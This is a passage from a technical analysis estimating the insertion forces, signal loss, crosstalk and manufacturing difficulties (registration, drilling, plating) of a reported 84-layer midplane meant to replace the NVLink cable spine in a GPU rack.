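Each compute tray has 576 signal contacts that must meet the board, and each switch tray has 1,152, plus ground contacts. For comparison, Lockwood counted 72 connector housings with 152 pins each on the compute side of one midplane in the 2025 Kyber prototype, or almost 11,000 pins. That is enough for 5,472 pairs, slightly more than Kessel needs. That midplane had cams to guide the blades into place, but Lockwood still worried about bent pins.

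A connector on a cable can move slightly because the wires behind it bend. Connectors pressed into a board are fixed relative to each other, so if one tray sits slightly to the left, shifting the board to match it would misalign the other 26. The rails on both sides of the rack therefore have to line up with the same board and with each other.

Trays must also go in squarely and far enough. Amphenol's *General Product Specification for MHD2 Backplane and Daughtercard Interconnect System* (2023), which covers a different connector from the one in Nvidia's racks, allows an angular error of 2 degrees. But on a tray with connectors 400 millimetres apart, 2 degrees would leave one end 14 millimetres short. Amphenol promises that Paladin HD's electrical behaviour will change only slightly when the connector is up to 1.5 millimetres short of fully mated. Over 400 millimetres, that limits the tilt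 to about 0.2 degrees, and any bow in the board lowers the limit further.

The force of insertion could easily bow it. By the earlier estimate from NVIDIA's total, each switch tray needs a push of about 330 pounds, or 1,470 newtons. For a board resting on supports at its left and right edges, with the force F spread evenly across the width, engineers estimate the bow in the middle as:

bow = 5FL³ ÷ 384EI

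Here L is the distance between the supports, E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the board's height and thickness. Suppose the board is 8 millimetres thick and 800 tall, with supports 450 millimetres apart and a stiffness of 20 gigapascals, which is reasonable for glass-reinforced laminate. It would then bend by 2.6 millimetres, well over the 1.5 that the connector tolerates. Clamping the edges rigidly would cut the bending to about 0.5 millimetres. Both figures are too low, because the calculation spreads the load over the board's full height when most of it would fall near the tray.

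The pushes from the front and rear each total about 3,000 pounds, since both faces have the same number of pairs. They would not cancel during assembly, because technicians insert trays one at a time. A backplane can rest against a steel plate, but a midplane has connectors on both faces, so any crossbars have to fit between them. The forces in Amphenol's specification also assume a rigid board.

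Power and coolant connections also need space at the back of the tray. In Nvidia's compute tray, coolant enters at the left rear and leaves at the right rear, and power comes in through clips at the back, according to Chu and colleagues. In Kessel, the back of the tray would presumably face the board. SpaceX could cut openings in the board, run the pipes and the busbar (the thick copper bar that supplies power to the trays) past its edges, or move those connections to another side of the tray.

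Carrying all the power inside the board looks impractical. The standard rack draws up to 220 kilowatts at 50 volts, which is 4,400 amps. If the board had two supply layers and two return layers, each with copper about 0.1 millimetres thick (the minimum in the backplane patent), each pair would have a cross-section of about 95 square millimetres across 450 millimetres. If the current entered at one end, the copper there would carry about 46 amps per square millimetre, many times what designers normally allow.

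The board can have openings, but they require more layers. In the starting case, cutting the clear width from 200 to 150 millimetres would raise the number of signal layers from 13 to 18 and the total from 27 to 37.

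## Keeping the signal readable: loss and laminate

If Kessel's trays are parallel, as seems likely, its longest signals must cross at least 0.56 metres of circuit board. At NVLink's speed, a narrow copper track of that length absorbs about 99% of a signal's power. A cable absorbs much less, so the board can replace the spine only if its designers keep the tracks short, use very low-loss materials, or do both.

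### Decibels, PAM4 and 50 gigahertz

Engineers measure insertion loss, the strength a signal loses between transmitter and receiver, in decibels (dB):

loss = 10 log₁₀(power in ÷ power out) = 20 log₁₀(voltage in ÷ voltage out)

A loss of 3 dB halves the power, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth of the power and a tenth of the voltage. Losses along a route add up. After 30 dB, a signal that started at 0.2 volts arrives at about 6 millivolts.

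NVLink uses a method called PAM4, in which the transmitter picks one of four voltages for each symbol, so each symbol carries two bits. A pair running at 200 gigabits per second therefore sends 100 billion symbols per second. The fastest pattern it has to carry alternates between high and low, and one full cycle of that pattern takes two symbols. This gives what engineers call the Nyquist frequency:

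200 gigabits per second ÷ 2 bits per symbol ÷ 2 symbols per cycle = 50 gigahertz

Real links run slightly faster because they also carry error-correction bits. Chu and colleagues use the label 224G for each direction, which gives 56 gigahertz. The estimates below use 53 gigahertz.

With two voltage levels, the same data would need 100 gigahertz. But PAM4's four levels are only a third as far apart, so less noise can turn one into another, as Finn explains in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*. *Advanced 400G-SerDes Modulations and Equalizers for GPU Cluster in AI Era* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the error rate. At the paper's limit of two wrong bits in 10,000, which error correction can repair, the formula requires noise about 20 dB below the signal's peak, or a tenth of its voltage. If the peak arrives at 6 millivolts, the total noise must stay near 0.6 millivolts.

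### Checking the lane rate

NVIDIA's figure of 3.6 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU fits either 72 pairs that each carry 200 gigabits per second in both directions, or 36 pairs that each send 400 gigabits per second out and another 36 that each bring 400 back. Wccftech mentions "400G SerDes" (a SerDes is the circuit that turns a chip's data into one fast signal), and Chen and colleagues also give a rate of up to 400 gigabits per second per lane for the new NVLink.

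Two-way signalling at 200G in each direction is the much more likely reading. Chu and colleagues describe it in detail, and the "400G" label fits if it is the total for both directions. Finn gives the same account but credits it to SemiAnalysis, so it is not a second confirmation. Finn also notes that Nvidia's own material gives only aggregate figures.

The slower rate is also physically easier to carry over a circuit board. Chen and colleagues simulated one-way signals at 440 gigabits per second, using the measured responses of circuit-board tracks between 40 and 442 millimetres long. PAM4 needs 110 gigahertz of bandwidth at that rate, and it failed on the longest track even with the most powerful receiver they tried.

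Two-way signalling keeps the frequency down but makes loss more harmful, because the receiver must subtract its own outgoing signal more exactly when the incoming one is weaker. If the incoming signal has lost 30 dB and noise must be 20 dB lower still, the receiver has to cancel its own signal by 50 dB, leaving about 0.3% of the voltage. Each extra decibel of loss requires another decibel of cancellation.

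### Where the strength goes

Fast currents crowd towards the surface of a conductor, an effect called the skin effect. At 53 gigahertz, most of the current in copper flows within 0.29 micrometres of the surface, so making a track thicker barely helps. The loss from resistance is:

copper loss in dB per metre = 4.34 × R ÷ Z

R is the resistance of a metre of the pair, including that of the ground layers carrying the return current. Z is the pair's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in the travelling signal. For the 0.14-millimetre tracks assumed in the layout, R is about 580 ohms. If Z is 100 ohms, the loss is 25 dB per metre.

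That figure is for perfectly smooth copper. Manufacturers roughen copper foil so that resin will grip it, and even bumps half a micrometre high are taller than the layer carrying the current, so the current follows a longer path. If roughness increases copper loss by a fifth, the loss rises to 30 dB per metre.

The insulation absorbs energy too. The signal travels as an electromagnetic wave partly inside the resin and glass around the track, and the changing field heats them. The loss is:

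dielectric loss in dB per metre = 91 × f × Df × √Dk

Here f is the frequency in gigahertz. Dk, the dielectric constant, describes how strongly the material responds to an electric field, and a higher Dk slows the signal. Df, the dissipation factor, describes how much of the field's energy turns into heat. Dielectric loss rises in proportion to frequency, while copper loss rises only with the square root of frequency, so the insulation causes a larger share of the loss as links get faster.

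Finally, part of the signal bounces back wherever the shape of its path changes, mainly at connectors and vias. *Inverting the SerDes Link Design Flow Process* (2023) describes an older design rule that kept the reflection from each via below about −12 dB and usually allowed two vias per channel. A reflection of −12 dB returns a quarter of the voltage but only 6% of the power, so the direct loss is 0.3 dB.

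Reflections do more damage on a two-way link, because the transmitter's own signal bounces back into the receiver beside it. A −12 dB reflection is 18 dB stronger than an incoming signal that has lost 30 dB. The receiver therefore has to model and subtract every significant echo from along the route, as well as the direct copy of its own transmitter's signal.

The unused end of a via, called a stub, can be worse. A stub about 0.8 millimetres long reflects a 53-gigahertz signal back exactly out of step, cancelling most of it. Manufacturers drill stubs away after plating, but some length always remains. *Plated-Through-Hole Via Design Specifications for 112G Serial Links* (2023) reports that stubs of about 0.25 millimetres were acceptable at 28 gigahertz, which suggests a limit near 0.13 millimetres at NVLink's frequency. The paper's second test board, supposedly identical but from another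 manufacturer, had much worse vias. SpaceX could have the same problem if it bought Kessel's boards from more than one factory.

### Cable against track

The following figures are calculated, because neither Nvidia nor SpaceX has published loss measurements for the spine or the board. They assume 0.14-millimetre tracks, a Dk of 3.1 and the same foil throughout. The cable has solid wires 0.25 millimetres across in a plastic with a Dk of 2. The Df values are examples for three successive laminate grades at 53 gigahertz.

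| | Df | Copper loss (dB/m) | Dielectric loss (dB/m) | Total (dB/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-conductor cable | 0.0002 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Board, M10-like | 0.0008 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Board, M9-like | 0.0014 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Board, M8-like | 0.0020 | 30 | 17 | 47 |

Per metre, the board loses three to four times as many decibels as the cable, and most of the difference comes from the copper. A round wire of this size has about two and a half times as much surface as the track, whatever the laminate. A board with perfect insulation would still lose 30 dB per metre.

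*Hot Chips' AI Rack Tutorial* (2025), from an annual conference on chip design, gives passive copper a reach of about 1 metre at 200 gigabits per second and lists Nvidia's cable cartridges as an example. Nvidia used cables to carry 200-gigabit network signals from the back half of its Blackwell compute tray to the front because, according to Chu and colleagues, the loss in a circuit board was too high.

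The Vera Rubin tray sends signals through about 500 millimetres of board, but at 64 gigabits per second, which means a signal frequency of 16 gigahertz. Chu and colleagues call even that challenging. Over that distance, the estimated loss for an M9-like laminate is 10 dB at 16 gigahertz and 21 dB at 53 gigahertz.

The simulations by Chen and colleagues are more encouraging. A signal with six levels (PAM6) got through the 442-millimetre track at 440 gigabits per second, about twice NVLink's rate in each direction. But the noise had to be almost 54 dB below the signal's peak, compared with 30 dB on the 40-millimetre track. The simulation also left out a second signal travelling the other way.

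### A loss budget from chip to chip

A signal from a GPU to a switch chip passes through both chips' packages, the tracks in both trays, two tray connectors, and the cable or midplane between them. Suppose each package loses 3 dB and each connector 1.5 dB. The GPU is 80 millimetres from its connector and the switch chip 120 millimetres from its own, in M8-like board. The longest cable is 1 metre, with 0.8 metres for the vertical run and 0.2 metres for bends and ends. On the board route, the connector holes in the midplane add another 1 dB of loss at each end.

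| Part of the route | Cable spine (dB) | M10-like midplane (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Two packages | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 200 mm of track in the trays | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Two tray connectors | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Holes in the midplane | none | 2.0 |
| 1 m of cable | 12.0 | none |
| 0.56 m of midplane track | none | 20.7 |
| **Total** | **30.4** | **41.1** |

On these assumptions the board route loses almost 11 dB more, so its signal arrives with less than a third of the voltage.

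How much loss Nvidia's chips can tolerate is not public. They must cope with the longest cable in Nvidia's own rack, which here means 30.4 dB. Designers of one-way links at this speed commonly aim for about 40 dB, but two-way signalling probably lowers that. The midplane's share is whatever remains after the other 20.4 dB on the board route, so the longest track that works is:

length in metres = (tolerated loss − 20.4) ÷ loss per metre

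| Loss the chips tolerate | M8-like | M9-like | M10-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.4 dB, as on the cable route | 0.21 m | 0.24 m | 0.27 m |
| 35 dB | 0.31 m | 0.35 m | 0.39 m |
| 40 dB | 0.42 m | 0.47 m | 0.53 m |

With the switch trays grouped in the middle, the average vertical distance between a compute tray and a switch tray is 0.22 metres, so most connections work even in the strictest M10-like case. But 56 of the 162 tray-to-tray connections are longer than 0.27 metres, and these must also work for each GPU to reach every switch chip at full speed. At 40 dB, only the two longest would fail, and a modest layout change could fix them.

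A wider track reduces copper loss because it has more surface, but it also makes the board much thicker. Doubling the width to 0.28 millimetres would roughly halve the copper loss and bring the M10-like route down to about 33 dB. To keep the same impedance, the insulation above and below the track would also have to double, increasing the spacing between ground layers from about 0.3 millimetres to 0.6. Wider pairs also need twice as many signal layers, so the starting layout of 13 signal layers would grow from about 4 millimetres thick to 16. Thickness therefore rises with the square of the track width, and deeper vias cause more reflections.

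By the same arithmetic, if about 40 of the reported 84 layers carry signals on tracks 0.14 millimetres wide, the board is at least 12 millimetres thick. A thinner board with the same number of layers would need narrower tracks, which lose more of the signal.

SpaceX could also reduce signal loss by using short cables in the switch trays, like those in Kyber's switch blades. They would cut the loss over a 120-millimetre run from 5.6 dB to 1.4 dB, though an extra joint would add about 1 dB back. The rack would still have NVLink cables, but far fewer and shorter ones.

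### From M8 to M10

The grade names come from Panasonic's Megtron series. According to Chu and colleagues, a laminate called M7 usually matches the Dk and Df of Megtron 7, whoever makes it. Within a grade, each laminate maker uses its own combination of resin and glass.

M8 and M9 laminates differ most clearly in their reinforcing cloth. Laminate is resin reinforced with woven glass, and ordinary glass has a much higher Dk than resin. *TrendForce's Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs* (2025) reports that the M8-class material for Rubin's switch boards uses a low-Dk glass called Low-Dk2, while the M9 material for its midplanes uses quartz cloth. Both use HVLP4, a very smooth copper foil, so the improvement from M8 to M9 comes from the insulation.

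Foil improved one generation earlier, when Nvidia moved from HVLP2 on its Blackwell boards to HVLP4 for Rubin's signal layers, according to Chu and colleagues. Smoother foil reduces the larger part of the loss. In the estimates above, removing all roughness would save 5 dB per metre, as much as moving up one laminate grade. But resin grips smooth copper less well, so laminate makers have to improve the chemical bond.

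Besides having low loss, quartz is stronger than glass, withstands more heat and expands less as it warms. But it costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and is harder to process, which lowers yield. For these reasons, Nvidia was considering a return to glass for the boards in the Vera Rubin compute tray when Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

*Technetbook's Nvidia M10 AI Server Material Testing and Shul Electronics PCB Rubin Ultra* (2026) reported in March that Nvidia had begun testing M10 samples and prototypes in the first quarter, expected final results in the second, and planned mass production for the second half of 2027 if the material passed. The samples used quartz cloth, but production versions might use Low-Dk2 glass to make manufacturing easier. Kessel's board might therefore not contain quartz even if it uses M10.

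Technetbook reports three suppliers in the tests: an existing M9 supplier it calls "Elite Advanced Materials", a Chinese company and a Taiwanese one. The first is probably Elite Material. *Taiwan CCL makers ride Nvidia's M9 shift* (Wang, 2026) lists Elite Material among the Taiwanese makers benefiting from demand for better laminates, along with Taiwan Union Technology, Iteq, Nan Ya Plastics and Ventec.

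No M10 test results appear to be public as of early December 2026, and public accounts of M10 don't include its Dk or Df. If Technetbook's schedule still holds, SpaceX can build prototypes from M10 now but would have trouble obtaining it in volume before late 2027. SpaceX hopes to have about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by then, so most of it would probably need standard racks or a board made of M9.

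### Crosstalk and skew

Loss makes crosstalk more serious because a weak signal is easier to drown out. With the 30 dB of loss used earlier, the combined crosstalk from all neighbours has to be about 50 dB below a transmitted signal, and lower still if there is other noise.

In the open parts of the board, designers can achieve this fairly easily. Between two ground layers, the field from a track fades quickly to the sides, by about 27 dB for each extra distance equal to the gap between the layers. With ground layers 0.3 millimetres apart, the 0.54-millimetre space assumed between pairs weakens it by almost 50 dB. (Wider tracks would lose this benefit unless the space between pairs grew too.)

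Crosstalk is harder to prevent in the connectors and vias, because signals there run side by side through the thickness of the board with no ground layer between them. Designers usually surround each pair of signal holes with grounded ones. These take up space that tracks could have used, so they can also add layers. Chu and colleagues warn that noise from power conductors can disturb signals too, and designers keep power and signals on separate layers.

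Skew is a difference in arrival time between the two halves of a pair. The receiver subtracts one half's voltage from the other's, which works only if they arrive together. At this speed a symbol lasts about 9.4 picoseconds, in which the signal moves 1.6 millimetres along the board. The 53-gigahertz part of the signal loses about 3 dB if one voltage arrives half a symbol after the other, and disappears if the delay is a full symbol.

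A right-angle turn makes the outer track of the assumed pair 0.5 millimetres longer than the inner one, which delays its signal by about 3 picoseconds. To compensate, designers follow a turn in one direction with a turn in the other, or add small wiggles to the shorter track.

The weave of the glass is a less obvious cause of skew. If one track runs above a bundle of glass fibres and its partner above a gap filled with resin, the first track's signal travels more slowly because the Dk around it is slightly higher. A difference of just 0.05 in Dk over 0.56 metres would delay it by 27 picoseconds, almost three symbols. Board makers reduce the difference with cloth whose fibres are spread flat, and designers run tracks at a slight angle to the weave so that both tracks cross glass and resin equally. Quartz also helps, because its Dk is much closer to that of resin. On Kessel's longest tracks,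 this may be as good a reason to use quartz as its lower loss.

### Fewer layers, better laminate or a shorter path

The earlier plan for Kyber called for 156 layers of M9 laminate. Kessel's reported design uses fewer layers, 84, but a better laminate, M10, which ServerNews expects to raise material costs.

Changing the laminate is the smaller gain for the signal. On the assumptions above, moving from M9 to M10 reduces loss over a 0.56-metre track by 2.8 dB, the same as shortening an M9 track by about 7 centimetres. Removing layers doesn't reduce loss along a track, but it can reduce reflections by shortening the vias.

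Shortening the path could reduce loss much more than changing the laminate. If the 156-layer plan was for one board serving all 144 GPUs, and that board was twice as long as Kessel's, its longest track would have been about 1.1 metres. A signal crossing that distance in M9 would lose 46 or 47 dB, before counting losses in the trays and packages, which is probably more than any chip of this kind can tolerate. Halving the path saves about 23 dB, eight times as much as the new laminate does. The shorter board may therefore be SpaceX's best reason for choosing a 72-GPU design.

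That comparison fails if 156 was the total for two boards of 78 layers. Finn cites a July SemiAnalysis report that put Kyber's board at 78 layers, and *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes boards for Rubin Ultra, the generation Kyber is for, as heading towards 78. Kessel's tracks would then probably be about as long as Kyber's. M10 would not be special to Kessel either, since Technetbook says Nvidia was testing it for Kyber's own midplanes. In that case there is little sign of a trade-off, and SpaceX faces roughly the same signal problem as Nvidia.

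Turning the trays at right angles would remove the long midplane tracks and leave 20.4 dB of loss, about 10 dB less than the cable route. But in a switch tray 800 millimetres tall, even a chip in the middle would be up to about 380 millimetres from the farthest connector. That distance would add 12 dB in M8-like board, for a total of about 33 dB.

The chips at either end of a link would also use less power, but only if the board's path loses less signal than the cables do. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) estimates that correcting for copper loss takes about 0.5 picojoules per bit when a signal only has to reach the edge of its board, and 4 or more on a longer link. At 4 picojoules per bit, correcting for loss in a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic uses about 115 watts, or 8.3 kilowatts for all 72 GPUs.

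## Making the board: lamination, drilling and plating

An 84-layer board goes through the same factory steps as an ordinary server board, but its maker must line up far more sheets and drill and plate much deeper holes. SemiAnalysis blamed the delay of Nvidia's Kyber rack on the difficulty of manufacturing its midplane, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*.

Nobody has published how Kessel's board would be built. The comparisons below use a typical 20-layer server board and an assumed 84-layer midplane, 450 millimetres wide and 800 tall, as in the layout example. Both have holes 0.25 millimetres wide.

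| | 20-layer server board | Assumed 84-layer midplane |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 2.5 mm | 8 mm |
| Two-sided inner sheets | 9 | 41 |
| Average distance between layers | 0.13 mm | 0.10 mm |
| Thickness divided by hole width | 10 | 32 |

The board's 8-millimetre thickness is a compromise between thickness and signal loss. With the 0.14-millimetre-wide tracks used in the loss estimates, 84 layers would be at least 12 millimetres thick. Fitting them into 8 millimetres requires tracks about 0.09 millimetres wide, which would lose roughly 8 dB more over the longest run, 0.56 metres.

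Ordinary factories may be unable to make a much thicker board, though. In *OKI Launches 124-Layer Circuit Board Technology* (Shaughnessy, 2025), staff of the Japanese manufacturer OKI put the limit for conventional manufacturing at about 7.6 millimetres, the thickness of their 124-layer board for testing memory chips. OKI's board shows that 84 layers is achievable, but it uses Megtron 6, an older laminate, and its layers are only about 0.06 millimetres apart. At NVLink's speed, tracks thin enough for that spacing would lose too much signal over half a metre.

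### Etching and inspecting the inner sheets

The manufacturer starts with cores, thin sheets of cured laminate with copper on both faces. It covers the copper with a light-sensitive film, exposes the track pattern on the film, washes the film off where the copper isn't needed and dissolves the copper there. Many factories now draw the pattern directly with a laser, which gives finer detail and better alignment according to *AI PCB需求放量、高阶升级趋势明确 打开设备耗材新空间* (许, 籍 and 乔, 2026), an analysis of board-making equipment for the brokerage China Securities.

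Dust or a scratch can break a track, and leftover copper can join two tracks. Cameras find most of these faults by comparing each sheet with the design. Errors in width are harder to see. The etching liquid dissolves copper sideways as well as down, which can leave a track too narrow. A track that is 0.01 millimetres too narrow still conducts, but the error is 7% of a 0.14-millimetre track and 11% of a 0.09-millimetre one, enough to change the impedance and reflect part of the signal.

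The assumed midplane has 82 inner faces, so the cameras have to check almost 30 square metres of copper pattern per board, compared with 6.5 for a 20-layer board of the same size. If they find a fault before pressing, only one core is lost. After pressing, nobody can reach the fault, and the whole board may have to be scrapped.

### Stacking and pressing

Sheets of prepreg, which is glass or quartz cloth soaked in partly hardened resin, go between the cores, and copper foil goes on the top and bottom. Counting one sheet of prepreg per gap, the midplane's stack has at least 85 pieces, compared with 21 for the 20-layer board. If a core is in the wrong place or upside down, the finished board has the wrong connections.

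Factories used to line up the cores by slotting them over metal pins, but the pins and their holes add alignment errors. I-Connect007's *Happy's Tech Talk #47*, a column by the board engineer Happy Holden, describes the method now replacing pins. The factory uses cameras to align small targets etched on each core, and a heated head welds the sheets together at patches near the edge. The factory can X-ray the welded stack before and after pressing to see how far each layer moved.

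In the press, heat melts the prepreg's resin and pressure drives it into the gaps between tracks. The resin then hardens, bonding the stack into one solid board. If too little resin reaches a gap, a void remains, which may show up only later as a blister when the board gets hot.

Copper makes the pressure uneven. If the midplane has 40 signal layers, each with copper 0.015 millimetres thick, a spot with tracks on every one of them has 0.6 millimetres more copper than a spot with none, and the resin has to fill the difference in height. In a 20-layer board with nine signal layers, the difference is less than 0.14 millimetres. Designers reduce it by filling empty areas with unused copper. Degerstrom, Smutzer and colleagues did this on every signal layer of a 26-layer test board (*56 Gbps PCB Design Strategies for Clean, Low-Skew Channels*, 2016).

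### Registration: getting 84 layers to line up

Registration is how closely the layers line up with each other and with the drill. It is difficult because the sheets change size during manufacturing. Etching removes copper that was holding a core in shape, and in the press the resin flows, the cloth shifts and the materials respond differently to heat. A ground layer is nearly solid copper and a signal layer is mostly bare, so they shrink by different amounts. Altium's *Registration Challenges in UHDI* adds that thin cores and repeated pressing make the movement worse.

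Manufacturers compensate by drawing each layer slightly too large, based on how similar layers shrank before. Suppose the layers of the midplane normally shrink by 0.05%. The corners are 459 millimetres from the centre, so without compensation they would move inwards by 0.23 millimetres. The factory enlarges the pattern by 0.05%, but one layer shrinks by 0.07%. At the corners, that layer is out of place by:

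459 mm × 0.0002 = 0.092 mm

The drill has to hit a copper pad on this layer. If the pad is 0.45 millimetres across and the hole 0.25, a centred hole leaves a ring of copper 0.10 millimetres wide. Suppose the drill can be off by 0.05 millimetres. In the worst case, the drill and shrinkage errors add up to 0.142 millimetres, and the hole breaks out of the pad by 0.042 millimetres. Any hole more than 250 millimetres from the centre can break out of its pad. Halving the shrinkage error to 0.01% would reduce the worst-case total to 0.096 millimetres, which would keep the hole just inside the pad.

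A hole that breaks out of its pad may still touch copper on the other side, so the connection can pass its first test and fail later. If the break cuts the point where the track joins the pad, the circuit is open. Each signal hole also passes through more than 40 ground layers, and touching the copper in any of them causes a short circuit. Degerstrom and colleagues point out that even without contact, ground copper that has moved closer to the hole adds capacitance, which reflects part of a fast signal.

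Manufacturers can often hold layers within about 0.05 millimetres of their true position on complex boards with more than 20 layers, according to *Plated-Through-Hole Via Design Specifications for 112G Serial Links*. To check this, they etch a plus sign at the same spot on every layer and drill through its centre with a tapered bit. This exposes all the layers at once, so an inspector can measure the shifts from above. Achieving the same accuracy at the midplane's corners would require predicting the size of each layer to about one part in 9,000.

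An engineer's account in I-Connect007's *Material Matters* describes registration problems in a large board with far fewer layers than Kessel's 84, a 12-layer backplane measuring 450 by 500 millimetres. Often about 30% of the boards failed electrical test, mostly because poor registration caused short circuits. The engineer ground failed boards down to the faults and found that usually only one corner had moved too far, though the corner varied. The thinnest cores moved most.

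The cause was uneven internal stress in the laminate maker's large sheets, which was higher at the corners than in the middle. Ten boards made only from the middles of sheets all passed. Using only the middles wasted too much material for regular production, so the engineer built each board from cores cut from the same part of the sheet. The engineer also got the supplier to use one style of glass cloth throughout. After these changes, 97 to 100% of boards in several batches were good.

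Kessel's board would probably need similar care with every sheet. That backplane had five cores, the thinnest 0.25 millimetres thick, while the assumed midplane has 41, most of them 0.1 millimetres or thinner. The midplane is also too tall for the standard 457-by-610-millimetre panel that Degerstrom and colleagues used, so SpaceX would need a factory with oversized presses, drilling machines and plating tanks.

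Larger pads would make registration easier. AtlasPCB, a board vendor, gives the example of a 0.65-millimetre pad around a 0.3-millimetre hole, which leaves a ring of 0.175 millimetres. But large pads also add capacitance, and they were the main reason for the poor vias on the second test board in the 112G paper. The manufacturer had enlarged the pads without the designers' approval, and the designers never learned why.

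### Drilling, and what quartz does to the drill

Before drilling, the factory uses X-rays to find targets inside the pressed board and adjusts the drilling pattern to match where the layers ended up. In tests reported in *Deposition of Diamond Coatings on Ultrathin Microdrills for PCB Board Drilling*, a 0.8-millimetre drill bit ran at 65,000 turns a minute and a 0.125-millimetre bit at 180,000.

A 0.25-millimetre bit that reaches through 8 millimetres of board is 32 times as long as it is wide, so it bends easily and the hole can drift as it gets deeper. Such bits exist, since the Hong Kong brokerage KGI (2025) reports that the length-to-width ratio of drill bits has risen from 20 to between 30 and 40. Drilling halfway from each face needs only half the reach, but the two halves have to line up. OKI drills its 124-layer board this way. If each half is off by 0.05 millimetres in opposite directions,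 the wall has a step of 0.1 millimetres in the middle, which is 40% of the hole's width.

A worn drill bit tears and rubs instead of cutting. According to *Simulation of Temperature Field in Micro-EDM Assisted Machining of Micro-Holes*, it can leave burrs, which may cause short circuits, or spread the edge of an inner copper layer into a "nail head", which can stop the finished hole from conducting. Very small bits also tend to break before they wear out, and a broken bit lodged deep in an 84-layer board could ruin the board.

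Quartz cloth, used in M9 laminate and in the M10 samples, wears drill bits out quickly. The best-known figures come from a seller of carbide rods for drill bits, who says on an exhibitor's page for the Taiwanese machine-tool show TMTS that a bit lasts 10,000 holes in standard board and as few as 200 in M9. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker gave a milder figure, writing that bits wear out 10 times faster than normal as boards approach 78 layers. Bits can need frequent replacement even in boards without quartz. *Characterisation of Thick Gaseous Electron Multipliers as charge readout* (2025) reports a CERN workshop's estimate that it had to replace bits about every 1,000 holes when making particle detectors, where hole quality is critical.

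If Kessel's connectors need one hole for each of the 20,736 signal contacts and an equal number for ground, the board would need 41,472 holes for them.

| Holes per bit | Basis | Bits per board |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Standard board | 5 |
| 1,000 | Ten times the normal wear | 42 |
| 200 | Worst case for M9 | 208 |

The real number could be higher, because none of these figures is for a board 8 millimetres thick and 许 and colleagues say that AI boards also use more bits per hole. Manufacturers often start a deep hole with a short, stiff bit and finish it with longer ones.

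Diamond coatings make a drill bit last 4.5 to 15 times as long but raise its price 3 to 10 times, according to a brokerage report summarised in 中财网's *AI驱动PCB钻针“通胀” 价值重估正当时* (2026). Depending on where a bit falls in those ranges, the cost per hole could drop by 80% or more than double. Longer-lasting bits also save time, because the machine stops for each change of bit. At 20 seconds per change, 208 bits would add more than an hour to drilling one board.

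No figures for drill wear in M10 appear to be public. Technetbook reported that production M10 might use Low-Dk2 glass instead of quartz. If so, the wear should be less severe.

### Cleaning and plating a hole 32 times as deep as it is wide

Friction from the drill melts resin and smears it over the cut edges of the copper layers. The factory removes the smear with a strong oxidising liquid or with plasma, a reactive gas. If a film of resin remains, the plating sits on the film instead of the copper. Such a joint may conduct weakly at first and break when the board heats up. Too much cleaning is also harmful because it eats away the resin and exposes the ends of the fibres.

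Plating copper can then creep along the fibres, which engineers call wicking. The 112G paper reports copper reaching about 0.05 millimetres into the wall on several boards. This makes the hole electrically wider and brings it closer to the ground layers, which leaves less room for registration errors.

To plate the holes, the factory first uses a chemical bath to deposit a very thin layer of copper over the whole wall of each hole, including the resin and cloth, so that the wall conducts electricity. Rough walls make it harder to get this layer even. The factory then puts the board in a second bath and passes a current through it, which makes copper dissolved in the liquid build up on the walls.

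The second stage is where depth matters most. Engineers compare depth and width with the aspect ratio:

aspect ratio = board thickness ÷ hole width = 8 mm ÷ 0.25 mm = 32

The hole itself holds very little copper. Suppose the wall needs a layer 0.025 millimetres thick and the bath contains 20 grams of copper per litre. The finished wall then contains as much copper as about 180 fillings of the hole. Fresh liquid has to flow in again and again, and it runs slowly through a long narrow hole. With the same pressure across the board, the time to replace the liquid increases with the square of the aspect ratio:

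(32 ÷ 10)² ≈ 10

Each change of liquid therefore takes about 10 times as long in the midplane as in the 20-layer board. The liquid resists the current flowing to the middle of the hole, so more of the copper settles near the ends. For holes of equal width, the voltage lost on the way also rises with the square of the depth.

As a result, the copper wall is thick at the ends of the hole and thin in the middle. If the ends close up first, they trap liquid in a void. *Process Integration and Reliability Challenges of Through-Glass Vias for Glass-Based Advanced Packaging* describes the same failures in deep holes through glass. On a circuit board, thin copper in the middle can pass an electrical test and then crack when heat makes the laminate expand. The factory has to cut up a sample and look at the wall under a microscope to find the thin copper.

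Manufacturers can lower the current and plate for longer, reverse the current in short pulses to strip copper from the ends, or add chemicals that slow growth where the current is strongest. In experiments reported in *Structure Performance Correlation of N-Heterocyclic Oligomer Leveler for Acid Copper Plating*, the copper in the middle of the hole averaged 56% of the surface thickness without such an additive and 85% with the best one. To get 0.025 millimetres in the middle, the factory would have to plate 0.045 millimetres on the surface without the additive and 0.030 with it. Thicker surface copper is harder to etch accurately.

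Degerstrom and colleagues called a ratio of 8 to 1 very easy. As a rough guide, around 10 to 1 is routine, and specialists in thick boards for testing chips advertise 20 or 30 to 1, sometimes more. KGI's figure of 30 to 40 applies to drill bits, and a hole that can be drilled can't always be plated well. At 32 to 1, the midplane would be at or beyond the top of the usual specialist range. If it were 12 millimetres thick, its ratio would be 48 to 1. Wider holes of 0.4 millimetres would bring an 8-millimetre board down to 20 to 1, but they would leave less space for the tracks and add capacitance.

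### Back-drilling the stubs

A plated hole conducts all the way through the board, so the part beyond the track it connects to forms an unused stub. If the track is near the connector's face, the stub can be almost as long as the board is thick. A stub 7 millimetres long would cancel the signal at about 6 gigahertz and again roughly every 12 gigahertz above that, making NVLink's signals unreadable.

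To remove the stub, the factory drills the hole again from the far face with a slightly wider bit, which strips out the copper. The bit has to stop just short of the layer with the track. If it goes too deep, it cuts the connection, which an electrical test shows as an open circuit. If it stops too early, part of the stub remains, but the connection still passes the test.

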